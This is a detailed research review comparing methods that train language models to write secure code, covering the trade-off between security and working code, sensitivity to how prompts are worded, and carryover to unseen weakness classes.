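These figures overstate the net loss, because the trained model may have solved other tasks that the original got wrong. Some programs would also have failed if the original model had tried again. But the losses are too large for these effects to explain fully, and overall the methods reduced the number of working programs.

The researchers then read the cases in which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had gone from writing working but insecure code to writing broken code with no detected flaw. In 75% of SVEN's 69 cases and 60% of SafeCoder's 20, the model had removed the code responsible for the vulnerability without replacing it. Another 9% of SVEN's cases were nonsense, such as a single repeated word. In a quarter of SafeCoder's cases, the program still had a vulnerability that all three analysers had missed.

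On average across all the methods, training also made about 4% of the previously secure programs on BigCodeBench insecure, and about 7% of those on the other set.

Huang and colleagues found milder results. They used short tasks built around known weaknesses and ran both unit tests and static analysis on the same programs. The table averages their results over five models. "Instruction only" means they prompted the original model to write secure code.

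| Method | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86% | 64% | 22% |
| Instruction only | 84% | 66% | 18% |
| SVEN | 83% | 67% | 16% |
| SafeCoder | 72% | 61% | 11% |
| Constrained decoding | 84% | 72% | 12% |
| DeepGuard | 85% | 75% | 10% |

On average, a larger share of working programs were secure with SafeCoder than with SVEN (85% against 81%), but a smaller share of all programs were both secure and correct, because so much of SafeCoder's code was broken. SafeCoder raised the secure share of working programs for all five models but the secure-and-correct rate for only two. SVEN's advantage over a simple instruction was one point. The instruction was unreliable, raising Seed-Coder-8B's secure-and-correct rate by 13 points but lowering Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's by 7.

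Huang and colleagues designed DeepGuard, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals. But like Dai and colleagues, they found that SafeCoder breaks far more code than one would expect from its HumanEval scores.

### Five methods and no common yardstick

*Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reviews SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec, constrained decoding and HexaCoder. It argues that nobody can rank the five methods from published results, because their developers used different tasks, analysers and measures. An 80% security rate under CodeQL on one set of tasks doesn't mean the same as 80% under Bandit on another. The paper draws on existing results and two short examples of its own, and doesn't retest all five methods.

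In one example, SVEN generated a program that takes a login token from a web request and loads it with `pickle`, a Python module that can run code hidden in the data it reads. CodeQL found nothing wrong, but Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged the program. Tessa and colleagues think CodeQL lost track of the data because the program loads it inside an error-handling block.

The same team tested three of the five methods under one protocol in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026). They ran SVEN and SafeCoder with the models and settings their developers had released, and PromSec with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tasks came from CodeSecEval, a set of Python problems whose unit tests check both function and security. The team ran SVEN and SafeCoder ten times on each of 67 tasks. The percentages below are shares of the programs each method was supposed to produce.

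| Method | Wrote a program | CodeQL found no flaw | Program did not run correctly | Passed all unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 79.4% | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 73.4% | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 100% | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

Many of the SVEN programs that CodeQL passed must have been broken. CodeQL flagged only 13.1% of SVEN's expected programs, but 46.0% didn't run correctly. Even if every flagged program was among those, the other 32.9% passed CodeQL without running correctly. That is more than a third of the SVEN programs that CodeQL counted as secure.

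The paper's main figures for code that is both working and secure are different, at 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. They are supposed to count programs that passed the unit tests and that CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all judged secure. They can't be right, because adding conditions can't increase the number of programs that pass. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the figures almost match the share that GPT-4o alone judged secure (7.0% and 10.1%), so the researchers may have left out the unit tests by mistake.

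The low pass rates also don't show that training did any harm, because Tessa and colleagues didn't run the untrained models on these tasks. SVEN's models were weak at programming before training and might have done just as badly without it. The setup also limited answers to 300 tokens for SVEN and 256 for SafeCoder, which could have cut off longer programs. Other failures were minor. One PromSec program created a proper 2048-bit RSA key but failed because it was a plain script and the task required a function with a particular name.

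Dai and colleagues use a measure that gives partial credit to secure programs that pass only some of their unit tests. A secure program that passes a fraction p of its tests earns (eᵖ − 1) / (e − 1), so passing half of them earns 0.38 and passing all of them earns 1. Partial credit can change which method looks better. On their harder set of tasks, PromSec lowered GPT-4o's secure-and-correct rate from 4.0% to 3.5% but raised its partial-credit score from 10.7% to 12.3%.

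### When users word the request differently

A trained model may have learned to write secure code only for prompts like those in its training data. To test this, Tessa and colleagues had GPT-4o change the comments that describe each task. Some changes turned a comment into an informal question a beginner might ask, some removed most of the comments, and some reversed advice about security.

They first used each method's own security test. SafeCoder's share of secure code fell from 89.0% to 86.3% with informal questions, to 86.8% with most of the comments removed, and to 80.6% with reversed advice. SVEN started at 93.7% and fell further, by about 9 points with informal questions and 13 with reversed advice.

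The team interprets SafeCoder's results differently in its two papers. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* calls the method highly susceptible to changes in the prompt, whereas *Position* describes the drop from 89.0% to 86.3% as minor sensitivity. The second description is fairer. The reversed advice asks the model to leave out protection, so it isn't really a rewording, and a model that follows instructions will sometimes comply.

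Every change to the prompt raised PromSec's security score, from 88% to between 90% and 98%. Tessa and colleagues suspect that more confusing prompts lead to more rounds of repair. They also point out that the score came only from Bandit, so it could have risen because the repairs removed useful code.

The results on CodeSecEval look much worse. With informal questions, the share of programs that passed all unit tests fell from 5.8% to 2.1% for SVEN, from 3.0% to 1.3% for SafeCoder and from 13.3% to 4.8% for PromSec. In 670 attempts, SafeCoder's count fell from about 20 passing programs to 9.

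With the informal wording, however, SVEN and SafeCoder wrote nothing in about half of their attempts. SafeCoder produced a program in 45.7% of attempts, down from 73.4%, and SVEN in 55.5%, down from 79.4%. CodeQL passed 82% of the programs SafeCoder did write, down from 88%, and 89% of SVEN's, up from 83%. The informal wording therefore affected how often the models wrote a program much more than how often CodeQL flagged one. Without results for the same models before security training, it's unclear whether the training made them more sensitive to wording or they already were.

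### The cost to ordinary coding

Security training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to security. He and colleagues tested their adapted version of SVEN with eight weights for its KL term, doubling from 0.2 to 25.6, and the settings with better security generally had lower HumanEval scores. SafeCoder, which mixes ordinary data into its training, avoided this trade-off.

A KL term compares the trained model with the original on the programs in the security data, so it offers little direct protection for other kinds of code. If its weight is too low, the model loses other abilities, and if it is too high, the model barely changes. Huang and colleagues found both problems when they varied the weight in DeepGuard. DeepGuard's KL term also covers the tokens that make a program secure, so it works directly against the security training, whereas SVEN's applies only to the tokens that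 the security fix left unchanged.

Ordinary data can cover any kind of task the developer includes, and it doesn't hold the model to its original predictions on security code. But tuning on it can itself reduce a model's coding ability and general knowledge. Phi-2 solved 51.2% of HumanEval problems before tuning, 48.3% after tuning on the ordinary data alone, and 46.1% with SafeCoder, which adds security training. More than half of the total loss therefore came from the ordinary data. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all of CodeLlama-7B's loss came from the ordinary data. Its score fell from 39.8% to 27.1% with ordinary tuning and rose slightly, to 28.6%, when security training was added.

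SafeCoder's ordinary training data may partly explain why it did so badly in later tests. SafeCoder combines security training with a model's first round of instruction tuning, and He and colleagues say it doesn't cover models that have already had that tuning. At least four of the five models in the study by Dai and colleagues could already follow instructions. Retraining such a model on SafeCoder's older and smaller set of ordinary tasks could make it worse at programming even without the security data. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested the ordinary data on its own, so they can't separate its effect from that of the security data.

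More recent methods have had mixed effects on ordinary coding:

- **SecPI** changed scores on LiveCodeBench by between −6.8% and +2%. QwQ 32B, which gained the most in security on CWEval, also lost the most here.
- **DeepGuard**, without the adjustment it makes while generating code, raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's HumanEval score from 52.4% to 62.4% and Seed-Coder-8B's from 77.4% to 79.6%, but lowered DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's from 34.8% to 29.4%.
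- **SecureVibe** raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 general software tasks from real projects, by up to 4.1 points. Every version that Wang and colleagues trained did better than the original.

SecureVibe's gain probably comes from the practice it gives the agent in building features. Ordinary coding makes up 505 of its 1,648 fine-tuning examples, and its reinforcement learning gives partial credit for code that works but is insecure. The gain doesn't show that learning about security makes a model a better programmer in general. Testing that would require a comparison with an agent that had the same amount of practice on tasks that don't involve security.

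The drop in functional performance therefore depends largely on what else the training rewards. If a model can lower its loss or increase its reward by writing less code, it often does so, as happened when REAL and PurpCode rewarded security alone. Performance can also fall sharply when the security data covers only a narrow range of code and nothing in the training preserves the model's ability on other code. ProSec's model lost nearly two thirds of its score on ordinary tasks when Xu and colleagues included too few ordinary examples. Functional tests in the reward deal with the first problem, and a KL term or ordinary data reduces the second.

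### Which gains hold up

Several gains from security training remain when a program has to both work and be secure. SecPI gained 9.3 points on average on CWEval, SecureVibe gained 6.9 on BaxBench, and DeepGuard improved all five of its models, though Seed-Coder-8B improved only with the adjustment during generation. These gains are much smaller than SafeCoder's increase of 21 to 30 points in the secure share over ordinary tuning, but they are harder to achieve by deleting code.

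SecPI learns from examples of secure reasoning, and much of SecureVibe's improvement came from fine-tuning on successful solutions. The best results under joint testing therefore provide little evidence about the value of insecure programs as negative examples. SVEN and SafeCoder, which depend most directly on such programs, have the weakest results in these tests.

The secure-and-correct rate is also arguably too harsh on these two methods, because it counts a broken program and an insecure one as equally bad. Users usually notice when a program doesn't work, but a vulnerability can stay hidden until somebody exploits it. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, SafeCoder cut the share of programs that worked but were insecure from 22% to 11%, while the share that worked and were secure fell by only three percentage points.

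The secure share of working programs is the more relevant measure for a user who runs each program and asks for another if it fails. In the example at the start of this section, if each attempt is independent, this user would end up with an insecure program 25% of the time before training and 10% afterwards. The user would need 2.5 attempts on average to get a working program, up from 1.7. The extra attempts would take very little compute for a short function, but could take a lot for an agent that builds a whole web application.

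## Does the training carry over to weakness classes the model never saw?

No training set covers every way a program can be insecure. MITRE's catalogue has more than 400 categories, according to He and Vechev, but SVEN's pairs cover nine of them and SafeCoder's data covers 25. Attackers also find flaws that nobody has classified yet. Training against a few classes would therefore be much more useful if it also made models more careful about others, for example if a model that learned to avoid SQL injection also handled passwords more safely. Researchers test for this by evaluating trained models on classes left out of training.

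In the experiments described here, training on secure-insecure pairs carries over to held-out classes weakly and unevenly. SecPI, which uses no insecure programs, has the most convincing result, but that result comes from one model, and the table reporting it can't be right as printed.

### What a fair test needs

Two CWE numbers can refer to nearly the same mistake. CWE-787 is writing outside the memory reserved for a piece of data, CWE-125 is reading outside it, and CWE-119 is the broader category that includes both. A model that trains on CWE-787 and CWE-125 and then does well on CWE-119 may just be repeating a check it learned in training. A fair test separates classes by the kind of mistake, for example by training on injection flaws and testing on memory errors.

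Tests on unseen weakness classes also need to check that the code works. A model that has learned to leave out risky code will do the same for new classes, and without functional tests this would look like excellent generalisation.

A model can also do better on held-out classes because more of its programs work. Suppose that before training, 40 of its 100 programs work and 16 of those are secure, and that after training, 60 work and 24 of those are secure. The secure-and-correct rate has risen by eight points, but 40% of the working programs are secure in both cases. That share can also rise for reasons unrelated to security training, as it did on some of StarCoder-1B's tasks after ordinary instruction tuning. The right comparison is therefore with a model that has had similar training on ordinary code. To show that the insecure programs in particular helped, researchers would also need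 to train a model on only the secure ones.

Finally, the test needs enough tasks. Generating 100 programs for each task gives a precise result for that task but little information about others. In a test with 15 tasks, the average rises by 6.7 percentage points if the programs for a single task go from never secure to always secure.

None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions.

### Some gains with SVEN, almost none with SafeCoder

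He and Vechev tested SVEN's prefixes on CodeGen-2.7B with two sets of tasks from weakness classes outside its training data. They adapted the first set from the 2021 study of Copilot and the second from SecurityEval. For the second set, they chose tasks that CodeQL could check reliably and for which the models wrote plausible code, but they didn't test whether the programs worked. The table gives the share of programs that were secure, with the main test for comparison.

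| Classes tested | Tasks | No prefix | Secure prefix | Insecure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 trained classes | 18 | 59.1% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| 4 held-out classes | 12 | 53.4% | 77.1% | 44.7% |
| 13 other held-out classes | 17 | 49.1% | 57.3% | 44.8% |

Both prefixes had weaker effects outside the trained classes. The secure prefix raised the secure share by 33 points on the trained classes, 24 on the first held-out set and 8 on the second. The insecure prefix lowered it by 22, 9 and 4 points, respectively.

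Most of the improvement came from a minority of the tasks. In the first set, the secure prefix clearly helped on one task for CWE-119, on the tasks for CWE-502 (rebuilding objects from data that an attacker may have altered), and on two tasks for CWE-798 (passwords written directly into the code). On a task about file permissions, it lowered the secure share by 19.9 points. In the second set, results improved clearly on five of the 17 tasks and stayed about the same on the rest.

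The gain on CWE-119 is weak evidence of carryover, because SVEN was trained on two closely related classes, CWE-125 and CWE-787. The gain on hard-coded passwords is more surprising, since none of the nine trained classes resembles that weakness. But He and Vechev compared SVEN only with the original model. Comparing it with a prefix trained on ordinary, well-written code would have shown how much of the improvement was specific to security training.

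He and colleagues ran a similar test for SafeCoder, with a better comparison. They compared SafeCoder with ordinary instruction tuning on 15 of SVEN's held-out tasks, all in Python, from ten classes that SafeCoder's training data also lacks. The last column shows SafeCoder's gain over ordinary tuning in the main test of 60 tasks, which covers trained classes.

| Model | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder | Change | Change on trained classes |
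|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 | +29.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 | +24.6 |
| Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 | +21.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 | +26.5 |

The average change on unseen classes is 1.6 points, compared with about 25 on the trained classes. Mistral-7B is the exception, but its gain equals one and a half tasks going from never secure to always secure. He et al. conclude that SafeCoder doesn't generalise strongly across CWEs.

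SafeCoder's average barely moved, which is more damaging than it first appears because the test was fairly easy in one respect. Seven of the 15 tasks involve classes that the SecPI paper groups with SQL injection, such as running code supplied from outside (CWE-94) and building a query for an XML document from user input (CWE-643), and SafeCoder had trained on many examples of SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting.

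The two papers' results also differ less than their averages suggest. SVEN clearly improved on tasks from eight held-out classes, but SafeCoder's larger data set includes five of those eight, so they couldn't serve as held-out classes for SafeCoder. SafeCoder's 15 held-out tasks include only four on which SVEN had shown a clear gain, so SVEN had also made little difference to most of them.

### New languages are easier than new classes

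SafeCoder's ablations contain the material for a second held-out test, although He and colleagues didn't present them that way. In the run without their own pairs, StarCoder-1B's security data covered only SVEN's nine classes, and they published the result for each of the 60 tasks. This makes it possible to compare the run with ordinary tuning on two groups of tasks:

- 30 tasks cover 16 classes outside SVEN's nine.
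- 12 tasks cover four of the nine classes (path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection), but in JavaScript, Ruby, Java and Go. SVEN's pairs are all in Python, C or C++.

Averaging the published results gives these secure shares:

| Tasks | Ordinary tuning | With nine classes | With all 25 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes (30 tasks) | 67.2% | 68.3% | 87.2% |
| Trained classes, new languages (12 tasks) | 33.1% | 62.7% | 92.0% |

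Training on nine weakness classes made almost no difference to how often the model wrote secure code for classes it had not seen. It did carry over to other languages, where it nearly doubled the share of secure code for the same nine classes.

Some of the new classes left little room for improvement, because after ordinary tuning the model already wrote secure code at least 97% of the time on 16 of the 30 tasks. The pattern is the same on the other 14 tasks, where the share of secure programs was 30% with ordinary tuning, 33% with the nine classes, and 80% with all 25. On five of these 14, the model never wrote a secure program until its training data included that task's weakness class, and then did so at least 99% of the time. Two of the five involve checking another computer's identity before connecting to it.

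The training also carried over unevenly between languages. With the nine classes, the share of secure code for cross-site scripting rose from 16% to 92% in the Java task, but only from 0% to 1% in the JavaScript task. For path traversal, it rose from 0% to 100% in JavaScript and stayed at 0% in Ruby and Java.

Training on a class doesn't guarantee secure code for it. SafeCoder's data includes one Java pair for weak encryption keys, yet StarCoder-1B never wrote a secure program for the Java task on generating an RSA key. On a Go task about SQL injection, 100% of programs were secure after training on the nine classes, but only 5% were after training on all 25, even though the larger set had eight more Go pairs for SQL injection. Results on single tasks can swing this much, so a change of a few points in the average over 15 tasks is weak evidence.

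These figures come from one small model, evaluated only with CodeQL. For Phi-2, He et al. published only an overall average. It was slightly lower after training on the nine classes than after ordinary tuning, so it shows no sign of a benefit to other classes.

Other methods also carry over between languages. SecPI's training problems are all in Python, but it raised the secure-and-correct rate of four models by 4.5 to 14.0 points on CWEval's tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go. Chen and colleagues trained models on C and C++ with Tree-like Self-Play (TSP) and tested them on Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. TSP reduced the number of flaws from 106 to 57 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 93 to 41 for the 3B version, while fine-tuning on secure code increased the number for both.

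### Forty held-out classes in C and C++

Chen and colleagues also tested TSP on new weakness classes and make a much stronger claim than the SafeCoder paper does. They trained models on C and C++ functions covering 110 classes and tested them on 40 others. As in their other C and C++ test, a language model counted the flaws.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning on secure code | Self-play without marked points | TSP |
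|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 42 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 41 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 46 | 32 |

All three models produced the fewest flaws with TSP. The paper gives two different percentages for the reduction. The 24.5% in its abstract is close to the average reduction relative to the original models (47%, 13% and 14%). The 32% in its introduction matches CodeLlama's reduction relative to fine-tuning, from 50 flaws to 34. The text also gives 27 as CodeLlama's flaw count with TSP, but that is the number of files with at least one flaw.

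More importantly, the paper describes the test inconsistently. In one place, the test is 150 samples from DiverseVul, a collection of vulnerable C and C++ functions, covering 40 classes absent from training. In another, the 40 classes are those in CodeQL's standard benchmark. The first description fits the numbers better, because the 110 training classes and the 40 test classes add up to the 150 classes in DiverseVul. If the second is right, the model may have trained on some of the test classes.

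Even under the first description, Chen and colleagues separated the classes only by number. Training covered 110 classes, so many of the other 40 are probably closely related to one used in training. This makes the test much easier than SafeCoder's, where training covered 25 classes.

The result is solid only for CodeLlama. The share of CodeLlama's programs with a flaw fell from 34% to 18%, assuming the test has 150 tasks. The number of files with a flaw fell from 26 to 21 for one Qwen model and from 29 to 27 for the other, which could easily be chance.

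The test still gives some idea of what the negative examples add, because it includes fine-tuning on secure code alone. For CodeLlama, that fine-tuning removed 14 flaws, while TSP removed 30. For the Qwen models, it nearly doubled the flaws in one and raised them by half in the other, while TSP reduced them slightly. Negative examples don't guarantee this benefit. Self-play without marked points also trains the model to avoid its own continuations, but it left both Qwen models with more flaws than they started with.

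TSP may also have avoided the damage seen with fine-tuning because it seems to have changed the model much less. It raised the 7B Qwen model's HumanEval score from 51.6% to only 55.0%, whereas fine-tuning raised it to 73.3%. The fine-tuned model also wrote more flaws, perhaps because it finished more of the code it was asked for. Counting flaws can't rule this out, since an unfinished program has fewer places for a mistake. Functional tests on the same tasks would have resolved the question.

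### Held-out tests that run the code

Huang and colleagues report that DeepGuard also generalises to weakness types left out of its training. Unlike the SVEN and SafeCoder papers, theirs uses unit tests as well as static analysis. For the held-out types, the paper relies on the share of working programs that are secure. Broken code does not count as secure under this measure, but a drop in the number of working programs can go unnoticed.

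An improvement on held-out classes may also come from the adjustment DeepGuard makes while generating code, as Seed-Coder-8B's gain did in the main test. Showing that the model itself learned something general would require running the test with the adjustment switched off.

SecureVibe's tests of a coding agent are closer to real work. Wang and colleagues trained the agent on two sets of tasks, one covering nine classes and the other 39. They tested it on SusVibes, which covers 76 classes, and BaxBench, which covers 13. On tasks whose exact CWE number was missing from training, SecureVibe raised the secure-and-correct rate by 11.5 points on SusVibes and 7.1 points on BaxBench.

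These are large gains for a demanding test, but the agent also became better at programming. On SusVibes as a whole, SecureVibe raised the share of tasks with working code by up to 13.6 points. If that share rose equally on the unseen classes and half of the additional working programs were secure, this alone would add 6.8 points to the secure-and-correct rate. More working code therefore probably explains a good part of the 11.5-point gain, but the share of working programs that were secure would also have to rise to explain all of it.

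On BaxBench, the gain on unseen classes is almost the same as the 6.9 points the paper reports for the benchmark overall. Either better skill at building web applications or better general security habits would produce this pattern. The first explanation is plausible because many of the training tasks involve building the same kind of web application as BaxBench.

SecureVibe also separates seen and unseen classes loosely, counting dangerous file uploads as unseen even though they are similar to path traversal. The results support the claim that SecureVibe helps on tasks outside its training set, but they are weaker evidence that it helps with unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

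### Training on injection and testing on memory errors

SecPI's test comes closest to the standard. Wang and colleagues, a different team from SecureVibe's, point out that CWEs are often related, which makes it hard to build sets that don't overlap. They therefore sorted the classes by hand into two groups. One has 27 classes to do with injection and other unsafe handling of outside input, and the other has 15 to do with memory safety. The experiment then had three steps:

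1. They selected training problems whose CWEs all belong to one group, and dropped any problem that also involved the other.
2. They trained QwQ 32B on SecPI's reasoning traces for those problems.
3. They tested it on the CWEval tasks from the other group.

They then repeated the experiment in the opposite direction. These are the results as the paper prints them, with the change from the original model in brackets:

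| Trained on | Tested on | Secure-and-correct rate | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 73.3% (+8.9) | 51.3% (+26.0) |
| Memory safety | Injection | 89.3% (+24.8) | 68.8% (+39.3) |

These numbers can't be right, because the secure-and-correct rate can never be higher than the secure share of working programs. The abstract also gives the first gain as 9.9% instead of 8.9. The appendix lists the classes in each group, but its detailed results don't cover this experiment.

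The likeliest explanation is that the percentages are in the wrong columns while the changes in brackets are in the right ones. Under that reading, the results would be:

| Trained on | Tested on | Secure-and-correct rate | Secure share | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Memory safety | 42.4% to 51.3% | 47.3% to 73.3% | 90% to 70% |
| Memory safety | Injection | 44.0% to 68.8% | 50.0% to 89.3% | 88% to 77% |

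The last column is the secure-and-correct rate divided by the secure share. Its values fit the results of training QwQ on all the classes, where the same calculation shows the share of working programs falling from 84% to 71% across CWEval. If the two columns were swapped completely, changes included, the original model's programs would have worked only 39% of the time on one group and 46% on the other, which is hard to reconcile with 84% overall. Still, only a correction from the researchers could confirm which reading is right.

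If this reading is correct, the security gains are real and large, and they don't come from better programming, since far fewer programs worked after training. In the first direction, the number of working programs fell by about 20 in every 100, while the number that were both working and secure rose by about nine.

The groups aren't perfectly separate. The injection group includes CWE-676, the use of dangerous functions, which in C often means a function that copies text without checking whether it fits. It also includes CWE-134, which lets an attacker control the template used to format text and can corrupt memory in C. The memory group includes infinite loops and programs that request too much memory, which have little to do with reading or writing the wrong part of memory.

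The memory group probably contained few classic memory errors, because all the training problems are in Python, which manages memory automatically. Excessive memory allocation (CWE-789) was one of the most common classes in the full data set, with 107 problems. The model may therefore have learned from problems about resource use and then done better on injection. If so, the two kinds of mistake differ even more than the group names suggest, which makes the result more impressive.

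A less favourable possibility is that the reasoning traces mentioned the held-out classes. Wang and colleagues separated the groups by each problem's CWE labels, but the teacher model, DeepSeek R1, listed possible weaknesses itself, and its traces can include ones it then dismisses as irrelevant. A trace for an injection problem could therefore discuss memory errors even though the problem isn't labelled with them. The paper doesn't describe a check for this.

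The experiment also has no run that trained QwQ on the teacher's ordinary solutions to the same problems, without security instructions. It used only QwQ, which had gained more on CWEval than any of the other three models Wang and colleagues trained. Still, it is the only experiment here that deliberately separates weakness classes by kind, and the gains appear in both directions. Since SecPI trains on solutions meant to be secure, the result doesn't show whether any benefit from penalising insecure programs carries over to unseen classes.

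### The experiments side by side

The changes for SecPI and SecureVibe are measured in the secure-and-correct rate, while those for SVEN and SafeCoder are measured in the secure share, which doesn't depend on whether the programs work.

| Method | Use of insecure programs | Separation of classes | Functional tests | Result on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Contrastive loss | By number, with some close relatives | No | +23.7 points on 4 classes, +8.2 on 13 |
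| SafeCoder | Unlikelihood loss | By number | No | −4.0 to +9.7 points on four models |
| SafeCoder, trained on nine classes | Unlikelihood loss | By number | No | +1.1 points on 16 classes, one model |
| Tree-like Self-Play | Model's own continuations as rejected answers | By number, with two conflicting descriptions | No | 47%, 13% and 14% fewer flaws |
| DeepGuard | Contrastive loss and token tally | Types left out within one benchmark | Yes | Reported gain in the secure share |
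| SecureVibe | Checking the agent's tests, and lower rewards in reinforcement learning | By exact number | Yes | +11.5 points on SusVibes, +7.1 on BaxBench |
| SecPI | None | By kind | Yes | +8.9 and +24.8 points, from a faulty table |

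## What could make training on one weakness class change code in another?

SafeCoder's training hardly improved code in held-out classes, while SecPI's apparently improved it a great deal. At least four explanations could account for such gains, or for their absence:

| Explanation | What training changes | Where code should become more secure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared repairs | The model learns a fix that works for several classes | In classes closely related to the trained ones |
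| Existing knowledge | The model starts to use security knowledge it already had | In any class it knows about, in any language |
| Better programming | The model writes better code in general | On security tasks and ordinary tasks together |
| Surface patterns | The model learns to replace particular pieces of text | Only in code that looks like the training examples |

Several of these explanations could be true of the same model. Higher scores on held-out classes are consistent with all of them except surface patterns, so telling the rest apart requires other evidence.

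### Shared repairs

Unsafe file upload (CWE-434) lets an attacker store a dangerous file on the server, such as a script that the server will then run. As with path traversal, the program must not trust a file name that comes from outside. SecureVibe's hints for path traversal covered parent folders, symbolic links, file names and extensions, and keeping every operation inside one allowed folder. A model that learns all of these also learns much of how to handle uploads safely.

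SecureVibe's training had no tasks labelled as file upload. On BaxBench, the version trained with hints still did better than the reinforcement learning version on path traversal and file upload, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the two classes. Across BaxBench's three held-out classes (file upload, log injection and resource exhaustion), the version with hints did worse, with a secure-and-correct rate of 13.6% against 17.9%. Its advantage among these was therefore limited to file upload, as we would expect if file upload and path traversal share repairs, but the evidence covers only one pair of classes on one benchmark.

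Training on one weakness class seems to change code in another only when the two are fixed with similar code, not just a similar idea. SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting all come from mixing outside text with instructions, but their usual fixes have almost no code in common. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing values to the database separately, command injection by avoiding the command shell, and cross-site scripting by escaping special characters. This may be why SafeCoder gained so little on held-out classes even though about half of the tasks involved weaknesses related to SQL injection.

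### Security knowledge the model already has

A model can know about a weakness without thinking of it while writing code. According to Wang and colleagues, who developed SecPI, BaxBench showed that reasoning models write vulnerable code about as often as other models but avoid many flaws when told to think about security. If models write these flaws because they don't consider security, training on a few classes could reduce flaws in others by making the model consider it.

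Two of SecPI's results support this. Instructions alone produced most of QwQ 32B's improvement on CWEval. QwQ also improved when it trained on its own reasoning, which is very unlikely to have taught it new facts about vulnerabilities.

SecPI's researchers also looked at what the models wrote before their code. They used three measures:

- whether the reasoning contained any word from a list of security terms
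- whether it contained words specific to the weakness that the task tests
- how GPT-4o-mini rated the quality of the security reasoning

After training, nearly all of QwQ's reasoning on CWEval and BaxBench mentioned security. The share that mentioned the relevant weakness rose by 37 to 48 points, and the quality rating rose by 13 to 20. The share mentioning the relevant weakness is the most informative measure, because a model that had only learned to mention security would often name the wrong weakness. But it isn't conclusive, because a model that lists ten possible weaknesses for every task will often include the right one by luck, and the analysis shows only a correlation between better reasoning and more secure code.

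SecureVibe reports a similar link within a single model. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, passing the security test correlated with planning (0.29), protective code (0.47) and tests (0.20) aimed at the relevant flaw. The correlation for protective code is almost circular, since code that protects against the flaw is likely to pass. The one for planning is more interesting but fairly weak.

This explanation also has a limit, because training can't bring out knowledge the model lacks. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested whether language models can recognise flaws in existing code. Given enough surrounding code, the best models did fairly well (F1 of about 0.7) on weaknesses with a fixed pattern, such as integer overflows and infinite loops. They did worse on access control and on the family of weaknesses that includes injection. DeepSeek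 R1, SecPI's teacher, gave the right verdict on both versions of a program in at most 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

Judging someone else's code is probably harder than avoiding a flaw in your own short program. Still, if the transfer comes from existing knowledge, it should be strongest for weaknesses with a fixed pattern and weakest for those that depend on the application's purpose.

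### Transfer between languages

Python code for opening a file looks quite different from C code for the same job, so a model that had only learned to replace particular pieces of Python should improve little in other languages. A model that had learned to look for weaknesses should improve in all of them.

All of SecPI's training problems are in Python. The table compares its percentage-point gains on all of CWEval with its gains on the C, C++, JavaScript and Go tasks.

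| Model | Secure-and-correct rate, all tasks | Secure-and-correct rate, outside Python | Secure share of working programs, outside Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +14.0 | +31.0 |
| Qwen 32B-D | +7.2 | +5.3 | +19.2 |
| Qwen 14B-D | +7.5 | +6.1 | +23.7 |
| Llama 70B-D | +8.4 | +4.5 | +18.5 |

Outside Python, QwQ gained as much as it did overall, and the other three models kept between half and four fifths of their gains. Surface patterns in code don't easily explain this. SecPI mainly teaches a way of reasoning in English, and a sentence such as "the user controls this path" applies in any programming language.

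Models that learn directly from code show less consistent transfer. StarCoder-1B's gains in new languages, for example, varied widely from task to task.

The further evidence from Tree-like Self-Play is uncertain. Chen and colleagues claim that what their models learned from C and C++ carried over to four other languages, but the table for those languages repeats the CodeLlama counts that the paper gives for C and C++, so it can't confirm the claim. The Qwen results come from the same table and are uncertain for the same reason.

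### Better programming in general

Some of SecureVibe's gains on held-out classes could come from finishing more features. The published percentages for those classes correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so it is possible to estimate how much. The last column gives the number of secure programs expected if the agent had produced more working code but the same share of it had been secure as before.

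| Test on held-out classes | Works | Works and is secure | Expected from more working code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes (78 tasks), before training | 16 | 6 | – |
| After training with hints | 30 | 15 | 11 |
| BaxBench (140 tasks), before training | 44 | 15 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 55 | 25 | 19 |
| After training with hints | 56 | 19 | 19 |

More working code explains a little over half of the gain on SusVibes. On BaxBench, it explains somewhat more than a third of the gain with reinforcement learning and all of the gain with hints. The agent therefore learned something about security that applied to new classes, but the headline figures overstate how much. The numbers are small, so a few tasks either way would change these proportions.

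Other experiments show that models that get better at programming don't reliably write more secure code. In tests by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning on secure code made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B much better at HumanEval but nearly doubled the flaws in its code from held-out weakness classes. SecPI had the opposite effect on QwQ.

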